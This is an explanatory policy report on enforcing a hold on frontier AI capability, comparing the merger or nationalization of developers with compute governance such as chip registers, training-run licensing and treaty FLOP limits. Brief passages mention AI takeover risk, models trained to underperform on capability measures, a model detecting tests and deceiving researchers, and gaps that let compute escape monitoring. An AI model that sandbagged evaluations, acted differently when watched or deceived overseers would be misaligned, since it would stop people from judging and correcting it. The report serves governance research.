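# Compute governance as an alternative to merging or nationalizing frontier AI developers

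## Holding AI capability at a chosen level, and two ways to enforce it

A capability hold is a rule that no developer may build artificial intelligence (AI) above a stated level of ability until the rule changes. It is the strictest form of pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI with a given ability. A hold would mainly affect frontier developers, the few organizations (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train AI models at or near the highest ability yet reached. Customers could keep using existing models.

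The usual reason for holding AI capability at a chosen level is to give alignment research time to catch up. This research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them under human control. Supporters of a hold disagree about how to enforce it. Some think a government must first merge or nationalize the frontier developers, because no rule could restrain several competing companies. Others think the companies can stay separate, because they all depend on large quantities of specialized chips, which a government can count, license and audit.

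### Choosing the level

Slowing AI development is more useful at some capability levels than at others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, which left researchers little to study. Researchers can now examine real misbehaviour in current models, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

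*How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that a delay late in the process is more useful than an equally long delay early on, because the AI available by then can help with alignment research and governance. This favors holding capability at a higher level, just below the point where the AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

The group's candidate for when to start pacing aggressively is the Automated Coder, a level at which AI does all of software engineering. Its test for this is economic: an AI company would sooner dismiss every human software engineer than give up its AI. The forecasters' median dates run from 2027 to 2030, with substantial uncertainty around each. In one worked example, they suppose that full-speed development takes a year and a half to get from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a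 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that still kept the US ahead of China brings the risk down to around 40% in the same example. These figures are illustrative guesses, but on anything like them most of the danger comes after the Automated Coder, which is the case for stopping there. (The group itself proposes a range of pacing measures. The one closest to a hold is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which it treats as a stopgap.)

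An AI that can write all the code for an alignment experiment can also write all the code for an experiment that makes the next model more capable. Holding capability at this level therefore requires rules on how companies use the AI they already have, as well as on what they train next.

Someone also has to establish when AI has reached the chosen level. A regulator cannot directly observe whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, so a law would need a proxy. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's overall ability. Companies might train their models to underperform on such a measure, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the relevant tasks. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organization, is less confident in testing. It reports that OpenAI's model Astra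 could detect around half the time that it was being tested, and good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

It is still uncertain how close the Automated Coder is. In August 2026, IFP, a policy institute in Washington, found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but conflicting evidence on whether this had yet made models improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that it had, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Later evidence leans towards acceleration. In November, the evaluation nonprofit METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

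### Why one company will not hold alone

While a company holds back, its rivals can release better models and win over customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours adds that a pause would put a company further behind once AI research is automated. A month's pause today puts a company about a month behind. If a rival had thousands of AI copies doing all its research around the clock, the same pause could leave the company several months of progress behind, and the gap would grow for as long as the pause lasted. So a company probably has the least incentive to hold alone at the capability level where a hold would be most useful. In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

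Companies do sometimes pause development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. The Straits Times notes that Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

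Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a far more dangerous level. Waiting 14 days each time would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic describes its wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, so competition may not be the only reason the wait is short. Still, one would expect a short wait from a company that cannot count on its rivals to wait too.

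### Fewer developers, or a shared constraint

One remedy is to reduce the number of developers, on the argument that a single organization has no domestic rival to outrun. Consolidation, the general term for this, can take several forms:

- In a merger, frontier developers combine into one private company.
- In a public-private partnership, the companies keep their owners but do their frontier work in a joint project with the government.
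- Under nationalization, the state takes over the developers or their frontier work.
- In an international project, several states jointly run the one organization that may build frontier AI.

The other remedy leaves the companies in competition and constrains them all through an input they share. Most proposals choose compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring chips, data centres and their use. The companies could in principle agree among themselves to slow down instead, but antitrust law restricts such agreements, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions for safety.

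A developer uses compute mainly for training and inference. In a training run, a model learns from vast amounts of data. In inference, the developer runs the trained model, for example to answer a customer's question or to write code for its own researchers. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone with a copy of those can pass it on, whereas chips are physical objects. The paper lists four properties that make compute governable, some of which have held up better than others since it was published.

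Compute is detectable because frontier training often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. The largest sites still look hard to hide, but this is less clear for smaller or deliberately concealed ones. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute abroad, and the AI Futures Project worries about "dark compute" that escapes an international agreement.

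Compute is excludable, meaning a government can keep chips from a buyer, as the US does by restricting exports. Nobody can do the same with an algorithm once it has leaked. In 2026, compute is only partly excludable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggled American chips among the ways Chinese developers keep up, and IFP wants Congress to close gaps in the export controls.

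An inspector can calculate the most compute a company could have used from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This calculation still works, but it doesn't show what the chips were used for. By 2026, much of the worry is about AI that does research inside the company, and a chip running such a model may look much like a chip serving a customer. To tell the two apart, the AI Futures Project would send in auditors with extensive internal access.

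Finally, a few firms dominate several key steps in the supply of AI chips, including extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. This concentration is probably the property that has lasted best. ChinaTalk describes China as short on chips, and IFP still recommends tighter controls on American and allied chipmaking equipment, advice that would make little sense if the bottleneck had gone.

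A fixed amount of compute does not guarantee a fixed level of ability, since better methods get more out of the same chips. The two remedies also overlap. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the things that control over compute could support.

### Three tests

A comparison of the two routes turns on enforcement strength, intrusiveness and legitimacy.

Enforcement strength is the likelihood that an attempt to build above the permitted level fails, or that the authorities stop it in time. The attempt might come from a regulated company, a foreign state, or a covert project that develops AI on chips hidden from the authorities. Foreign states limit any purely American hold, whichever route produces it. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind American ones, or 13 to 14 months if they could not closely follow American work. The AI Futures Project estimates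 that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. A domestic hold can therefore last about a year before the US loses its lead, unless China adopts one as well.

Intrusiveness is how much the authorities must see, control or take over to enforce the hold. This includes intrusion on customers as well as companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance can threaten personal privacy and leak commercial secrets. More intrusion often makes enforcement stronger, so a route that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

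A hold is legitimate if the people it binds or affects have good reason to accept the authority behind it. That depends on its legal basis, who consented to it, whether courts or voters can correct it, and whether it treats like cases alike. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, while a hostile government could use case-by-case judgements of risk to punish a company it dislikes.

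### Where pacing stands at the end of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter asks for the ability to slow down and leaves open when to use it. IFP judged the word "pacing" vague and proposed a conditional version, in which the government would specify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its computing power and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

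Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Major developers backed the call, but White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were struggling to reach a consensus.

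On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei thinks it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi says that the evaluators' position is weaker in practice than on paper, and that the companies have stopped short of giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

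Two further proposals appeared on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and pacing of the frontier. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) explains that the testing element would let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, so he is not asking for an open-ended hold.

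OpenAI came closer to proposing a capability cap. Its statement calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The statement does not specify where the first threshold should be or who would enforce it.

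None of these documents legally forbids a developer from building AI above a stated capability level. On this evidence, a binding capability hold was still a proposal in early December 2026.

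## The case for placing frontier AI in a single project

Consolidation removes the domestic rivals that a developer could fall behind if it paused alone. Its supporters also think that one American project could pool the country's AI chips and get further ahead of China, which would leave more time for a pause. And they expect a government to protect one project from foreign spies better than it could protect several companies.

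### Who has proposed it

Developers could in principle consolidate by agreement. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. Definitions of AGI vary, but the term roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

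The clause was always a weak route to a single project. It bound only OpenAI, which would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a rival, although the original Charter was still on the company's website in June.

In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese summary, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main AI labs, and a single company so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. The merger is called the "Demis plan", presumably after Demis Hassabis of Google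 DeepMind. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single dominant company. He also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree, which is close to the opposite of the Charter clause.

Others want the state to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. This argument is mainly about ownership, so a nationalized developer could satisfy it while building as fast as before. Adam Thierer, who opposes such proposals, writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership.

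*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the most detailed case. The authors' firm, Gladstone AI, published it after a year of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists. Harris and Harris want the US to be ready to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks) in a secure, government-backed project. They leave its exact form open but expect a public-private partnership, because most of the officials and specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run frontier AI development day to day. Their goal is a lasting American advantage over China. They don't propose a capability hold, but much of their argument would apply to one.

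Some supporters add that consolidation is coming anyway, so it would be better to start early and design the project well. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes this. It argues that rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project can split the market and still cover its costs. And a government that wants to be closely involved can use defence contracts or partnerships with several companies.

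### One decision to stop

Suppose researchers find that the newest model is deceiving them, and nobody yet knows how to fix it. With several developers, the company that found the problem has to decide whether to stop while its competitors continue. Many of the company insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed did not expect their leaders, under pressure to release new capabilities, to act on such a warning. A single project would have no domestic competitor, and one order to stop would cover all American frontier development.

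Harris and Harris want the project designed from the start so that it can be halted. They would halt it if there were evidence of a serious security breach, if technical findings showed that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or if the oversight arrangements were close to failing. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control would each have to approve a risky training run before it began. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the project's leadership and have some authority over development.

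Separate companies would struggle to reproduce this by agreement. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and did not think the three needed an antitrust waiver. But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers. Sharing information is a long way short of agreeing when to stop. (A merger would face antitrust law too, unless the government arranged it.)

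The first of Forethought's three replies is that teams can race each other inside one project. This seems like a fairly weak objection to a hold. A team that falls behind may lose status or computing power, but the project's director can order every team to stop, which a director can't do to a rival company.

The second reply is that competition also benefits safety. Rivals scrutinize each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible. If a company broke a hold, its competitors would have the expertise to notice and a reason to complain. A single project that quietly exceeded its own limit would have fewer qualified outsiders watching it.

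The third and most important reply is that regulation could reduce racing without a merger. If every company has to stop at the same level, none of them loses its place by stopping. The companies now ask for something like this. OpenAI wants common standards so that developers who take longer over testing and security don't lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Amodei wants the rules in law because he sees no other way to get everyone to comply.

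In 2024, Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of this racing, but conceded that good regulation is hard and that this was one of the main ways its conclusion could be wrong. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. This is only modest evidence for consolidation, because a government that cannot pass rules to slow AI development will probably also struggle to merge the companies and run the merged project well. As Forethought points out, the good versions of both routes depend on the US government being competent, so they are likely to succeed or fail together.

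Forethought's very uncertain best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. That guess depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, far less than the 75% chance of takeover at full speed in the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Someone whose estimate is closer to 75% should care more about having a reliable way to stop, and should accept greater downsides to get one.

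### A longer lead

A national project would still have a foreign rival. Advocates of consolidation propose getting further ahead first, then using the extra lead to pause. Harris and Harris argue that a longer lead would give more time to develop tools for controlling a superintelligence.

By pooling chips, a single project could reach advanced AI sooner and so have more time to go slowly when it matters. Suppose American developers would otherwise reach the Automated Coder in January 2029, and China would follow seven months later, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate of the current gap. If pooling brought the American date forward by a year and left the Chinese date unchanged, the US could hold for 19 months instead of 7 before China caught up. Researchers would have the Automated Coder's help throughout the extra 12 months.

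In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that a US national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. This run would be 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4 and around 500 times the largest known in July 2025. The estimate assumes that the US government starts the project, that the project combines most private AI computing power, and that it spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak.

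They reach this figure in two ways. The first starts from money. Apollo's peak share of the economy would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assume:

- three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going on hardware
- chips that deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year
- a run of 100 days, at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed
- a low-precision number format that doubles the speed of the arithmetic.

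The product is 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The second method extrapolates Nvidia's US sales of AI hardware to estimate a national stock of about 27 million H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s). Berg and Ho think this stock could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority.

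Little of the acceleration comes from extra money. A national project would instead change who controls the chips. The Apollo-sized budget is in line with what Americans were already on course to spend on Nvidia's AI hardware. Harris and Harris report that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, most of it related to AI.

Pooling them would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute. Epoch's earlier work considered training runs that grow about fourfold a year, so pooling would move scaling forward by roughly one year. Berg and Ho give the same figure for consolidation without other help. The second year seems to depend on devoting almost the entire national stock to one training run for 100 days, which would leave very little for customers or alignment experiments. For a project that intends to hold, one year is the more relevant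 estimate.

Even one year is probably generous. Berg and Ho assume ample funding and political support, and they mostly ignore higher chip prices. They point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for test runs before a very large training run, however many chips they own. The end-2027 date also assumed three years of spending from 2025, so a project that began in December 2026 would presumably miss it. A one-year lead in compute also may not produce an equal lead in ability. Forethought expects a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas.

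China's reaction could shrink the lead further. Harris and Harris report that everyone they consulted agreed the US could not hide such a project, because of the energy it would use. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. But they argue that China is already pushing about as hard as it can, so provoking it would do little extra harm.

Forethought is less sure that pooling would extend the US lead. China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or blockade Taiwan to slow US development. If China is already doing all it can, the US keeps most of what it gains by pooling. If China could do much more, pooling could leave the US no further ahead and both countries closer to dangerous AI. Forethought accepts that China may be unable to respond fully if it lacks the chips. How much time consolidation adds for a hold therefore depends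 partly on export controls.

A government that has merged its AI companies to beat China may also find it politically hard to announce, a year later, that the project will pause. Forethought thinks this could make a pause less likely even if the lead has grown. Harris and Harris illustrate the tension between beating China and being able to pause. They want the option not to build superintelligence at all, and they warn against pushing ahead when it is close and the tools for controlling it don't exist. But they also make a substantial and lasting lead over China the project's top priority.

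The project's funding plan adds to the pressure to lift a hold. Private investors would supply much of the money and take a share of the profits when the project sold a new model. During a hold, the project could keep selling its existing models but would have no better ones to offer, so its investors would have a reason to want the hold lifted, much as shareholders in a private developer do now. A project designed for a hold would need to pay its investors another way.

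### Protection from theft and sabotage

A lead is worth little if another state can copy the model. Harris and Harris believe that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer, and conclude that the US has no real lead until it secures them. Theft would be especially damaging during a hold, because the thief could keep advancing from the highest permitted level while American developers stayed there.

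Harris and Harris's most concrete evidence concerns sabotage. They toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought he could destroy a key component of the roughly $2 billion facility for under $20,000. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. They also found that one Taiwanese firm makes 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers, which would make the chips an attractive place for a hostile state to install a back door.

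The evidence for theft is harder to judge. The paper cites anonymous insiders who said that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also cites public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. These cases show that China is interested in stealing AI secrets and has had some success, but none of them is a confirmed theft of a frontier model. The public version of the paper leaves out many passages for security reasons, and outsiders can't check those.

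The best argument that better security requires a single project is that the US may have to build new data centres, and one secure site is clearly easier to provide than half a dozen. Several teams have looked at whether an existing data centre can be upgraded to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and their preliminary conclusion is that it cannot. New sites may have to be far from cities and use parts that don't come from China.

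Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, other things being equal, because it would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be heavier and come sooner. A very large project could also offer more ways in than several small ones, since each additional employee and building adds a potential weakness. Forethought concludes that consolidation would protect models better against less capable attackers than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

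The government could also provide strong security for several companies or require them to have it. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this wouldn't work, although its researchers say they aren't experts in the subject. Harris and Harris want excellent security around the existing companies even if the national project never happens, and they describe the fix for the $20,000 attack as fairly cheap. Security therefore seems to be a stronger reason for the state to get involved soon than for it to merge the companies.

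Sabotage matters less during a hold than during a race. Harris and Harris note that an attack on a data centre can stop a developer from improving or using its best model for a while, but a backup of the weights is relatively easy to keep safe. A racing developer may lose to its rival during the repairs, while one that has already stopped would mainly lose some alignment research.

### Why a single project still needs control of chips

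If three leading developers merged and agreed to pause capability advances, a fourth company could hire some of their researchers, rent a large data centre and continue the work. A single project can hold capability in place only if nobody else can start a second. Supporters of consolidation often don't emphasize this condition, but most of their detailed plans include it.

The case for a single project is clearest in Forethought's working note *An international project to develop AGI*, which proposes a project meant to remove foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. The main aim is at least a temporary monopoly on AGI development, which would let the project slow down when AI begins to improve very fast. The author thinks pauses of even a few months could make a great difference. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites.

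The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that are essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be in the US, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. This changes the usual argument for a single project, since several governments could have the means to stop it. (The author doubts that the US would accept the kill switches, and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it.)

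The project's monopoly depends on controlling compute. Under the draft treaty, members may not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approves, and they must accept oversight to verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Members may buy frontier chips. Countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade. The author also suggests that manufacturers might sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project.

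The American plans also depend on controlling compute. Berg and Ho define their national project partly by its control of private compute. Harris and Harris count on slowing China down, and they cite the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who has called American export controls on AI hardware the main limit on Chinese progress. They also want the project to develop tamper-proof monitoring for chips, because they think the US could not trust China to keep an agreement without it. Even the scenario that Altman rejected ends with the winning firm controlling chips. In The Information's headline, that firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors that run most AI.

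Roughly 290,000 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, given about the speed of an H100 (10^15 operations a second) and the 40% utilization that Berg and Ho assume. That is about 1% of the 27 million H100-equivalents in their national stock. A government could therefore merge every frontier developer and still lose control if an unauthorized group obtained one chip in a hundred.

Consolidation makes the rule on chips simpler to apply. When only one organization may train frontier models, inspectors can treat any other very large training run as a violation, without deciding whether a company has stayed within its limits. But unless the project took over every large data centre, hundreds of thousands of chips would still be outside it, running existing models for customers, and inspectors would need to make sure nobody switched them to training. A government able to do that would already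 have much of what it needs to enforce a hold on several companies.

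## Licensing training runs while companies stay separate

A merger helps enforce a hold because one order can stop every leading developer. Supporters of licensing think a government could give the same order to separate companies. If nobody may start a large training run without a licence, the government can stop every company at once by refusing to issue licences.

Regulators would have few companies to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that oversight can focus on five to ten of the largest. It also finds that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear material. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three firms, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

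Close supervision of private companies is also fairly ordinary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

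The weakness of licensing is that companies would still have a motive to race. A licensed company would still gain a great deal by secretly training a better model than its rivals, so inspectors would always have to stay vigilant.

### From registering chips to stopping a run

The November 2025 paper by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a draft treaty. The US and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body under them would run it. A single government could adopt most of the same licensing steps in its own law, although a US-only version would be useful only until China caught up.

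A company could evade a licence by training without permission in a known data centre, or by building a data centre the authorities don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the two violations inspectors need to detect. Licensing therefore has to begin with the chips, before anyone proposes a training run.

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared data centre. A cluster means chips that share a site or have a fast enough connection to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own enough to be affected. The country would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone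 moving chips would need to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

A developer that wants to train a model above a certain size declares its plan, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors can examine this material at the developer's site, under supervision, but may not take any of it away. If the developer doesn't show the inspectors enough, the technical body can refuse the run.

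A training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site at the data centre, and either country can refuse. The inspectors check that the code uses only training methods on an approved list, because a new method might produce a much more capable model from the same amount of compute. A new method would also be evidence that someone had done research the treaty bans.

During the run, the technical body can ask for saved copies of the partly trained model and examine what it can do. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or every run of the same kind.

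Inspectors also need to know that the chips are doing only the declared work. Scher and colleagues suggest using cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They also suggest slowing the connections between chips, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Another MIRI document, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes that operators commit to records of their work in advance, so that inspectors need to check only a random sample. These records could show whether chips were training a model or running one.

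A country that discovers an unlicensed run above the limits must report and stop it, and the run can resume only if the technical body agrees. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer couldn't defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. If a country breaks the rules, the other members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI development.

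Stopping the run probably deters a company more than a fine does. A company might pay a large fine for a decisive lead over its competitors, but an unfinished model gives it much less of a lead. Stopping the run works as a deterrent only if inspectors find it early.

### MIRI's thresholds, counted in chips

The MIRI draft sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
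- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.
- Developers must declare any run above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for it. Smaller runs need no permission.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set their main limit on training compute. To leave a margin for better training methods, they put it a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. This is far lower than the 10^27 FLOP limit in Forethought's draft treaty for an international project.

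Existing models need a separate rule because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. Governments can still try to prevent large improvements, which require many chips.

An H100 running at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for 10^27 FLOP, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run at the 10^24 FLOP limit therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, for example 1,000 chips working for 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to the other limits and to two real training runs. For the larger run, it uses the roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Berg and Ho's figures imply for the largest run known in July 2025.

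| Training run | FLOP | Chip-days | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | 10^22 | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours |
| Limit for existing models | 10^23 | 2,900 | 6 months | 3 days |
| Limit for new models | 10^24 | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 87,000 | 15 years | 87 days |
| Largest known in July 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 11.6 million | 2,000 years | 32 years |

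For the 16-chip cluster, Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times of 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could complete a training run large enough to need approval, but would find it impractical to reach the limit for new models.

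The limit for existing models looks easier to break. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. Someone could download a capable model and train it past the limit without owning enough chips to have to register them. The draft would let the technical body lower the registration size, and mentions 8 H100s as a possibility. That would only double the time, and MIRI already expects clusters of 16 to be hard to find.

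The low limit for new models creates a similar difficulty. To train a model with 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 290 chips, which would cost roughly $9 million at 2025 prices. Training with 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes 290,000 chips. Forbidding smaller runs gives a wider margin of safety, but inspectors then have to find much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, that it's unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and that below 100 it may become quite difficult.

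The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change one immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both approve it. Neither government can permanently raise the ceiling alone. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. They think this could take decades. Until then, the technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving cars, including for some runs above 10^24 FLOP.

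The draft licenses training but mostly leaves inference alone, because in August 2025 its authors didn't think that existing models could obviously do much to advance AI research. They warn that once a model can substantially automate this research, governments will also need to control how people run it. METR's recent evidence of AI-assisted progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is close, if it hasn't already arrived. A government that adopted the draft now would freeze training but leave developers with much more capable models than the authors had in mind, so it would probably have to license some uses of those models too.

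### Plan A, in which the ceiling rises

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a more permissive regime called Plan A. It is written as a scenario, but the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, summarizes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

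The two governments first tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. They then trace existing chips and move almost all of them into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other country is doing. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

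Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models in these data centres and selling their services. Their models have to stay below a capability ceiling, which the US and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. From the early 2030s, the companies train more capable models fairly quickly. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the top human geniuses and use it to work on alignment.

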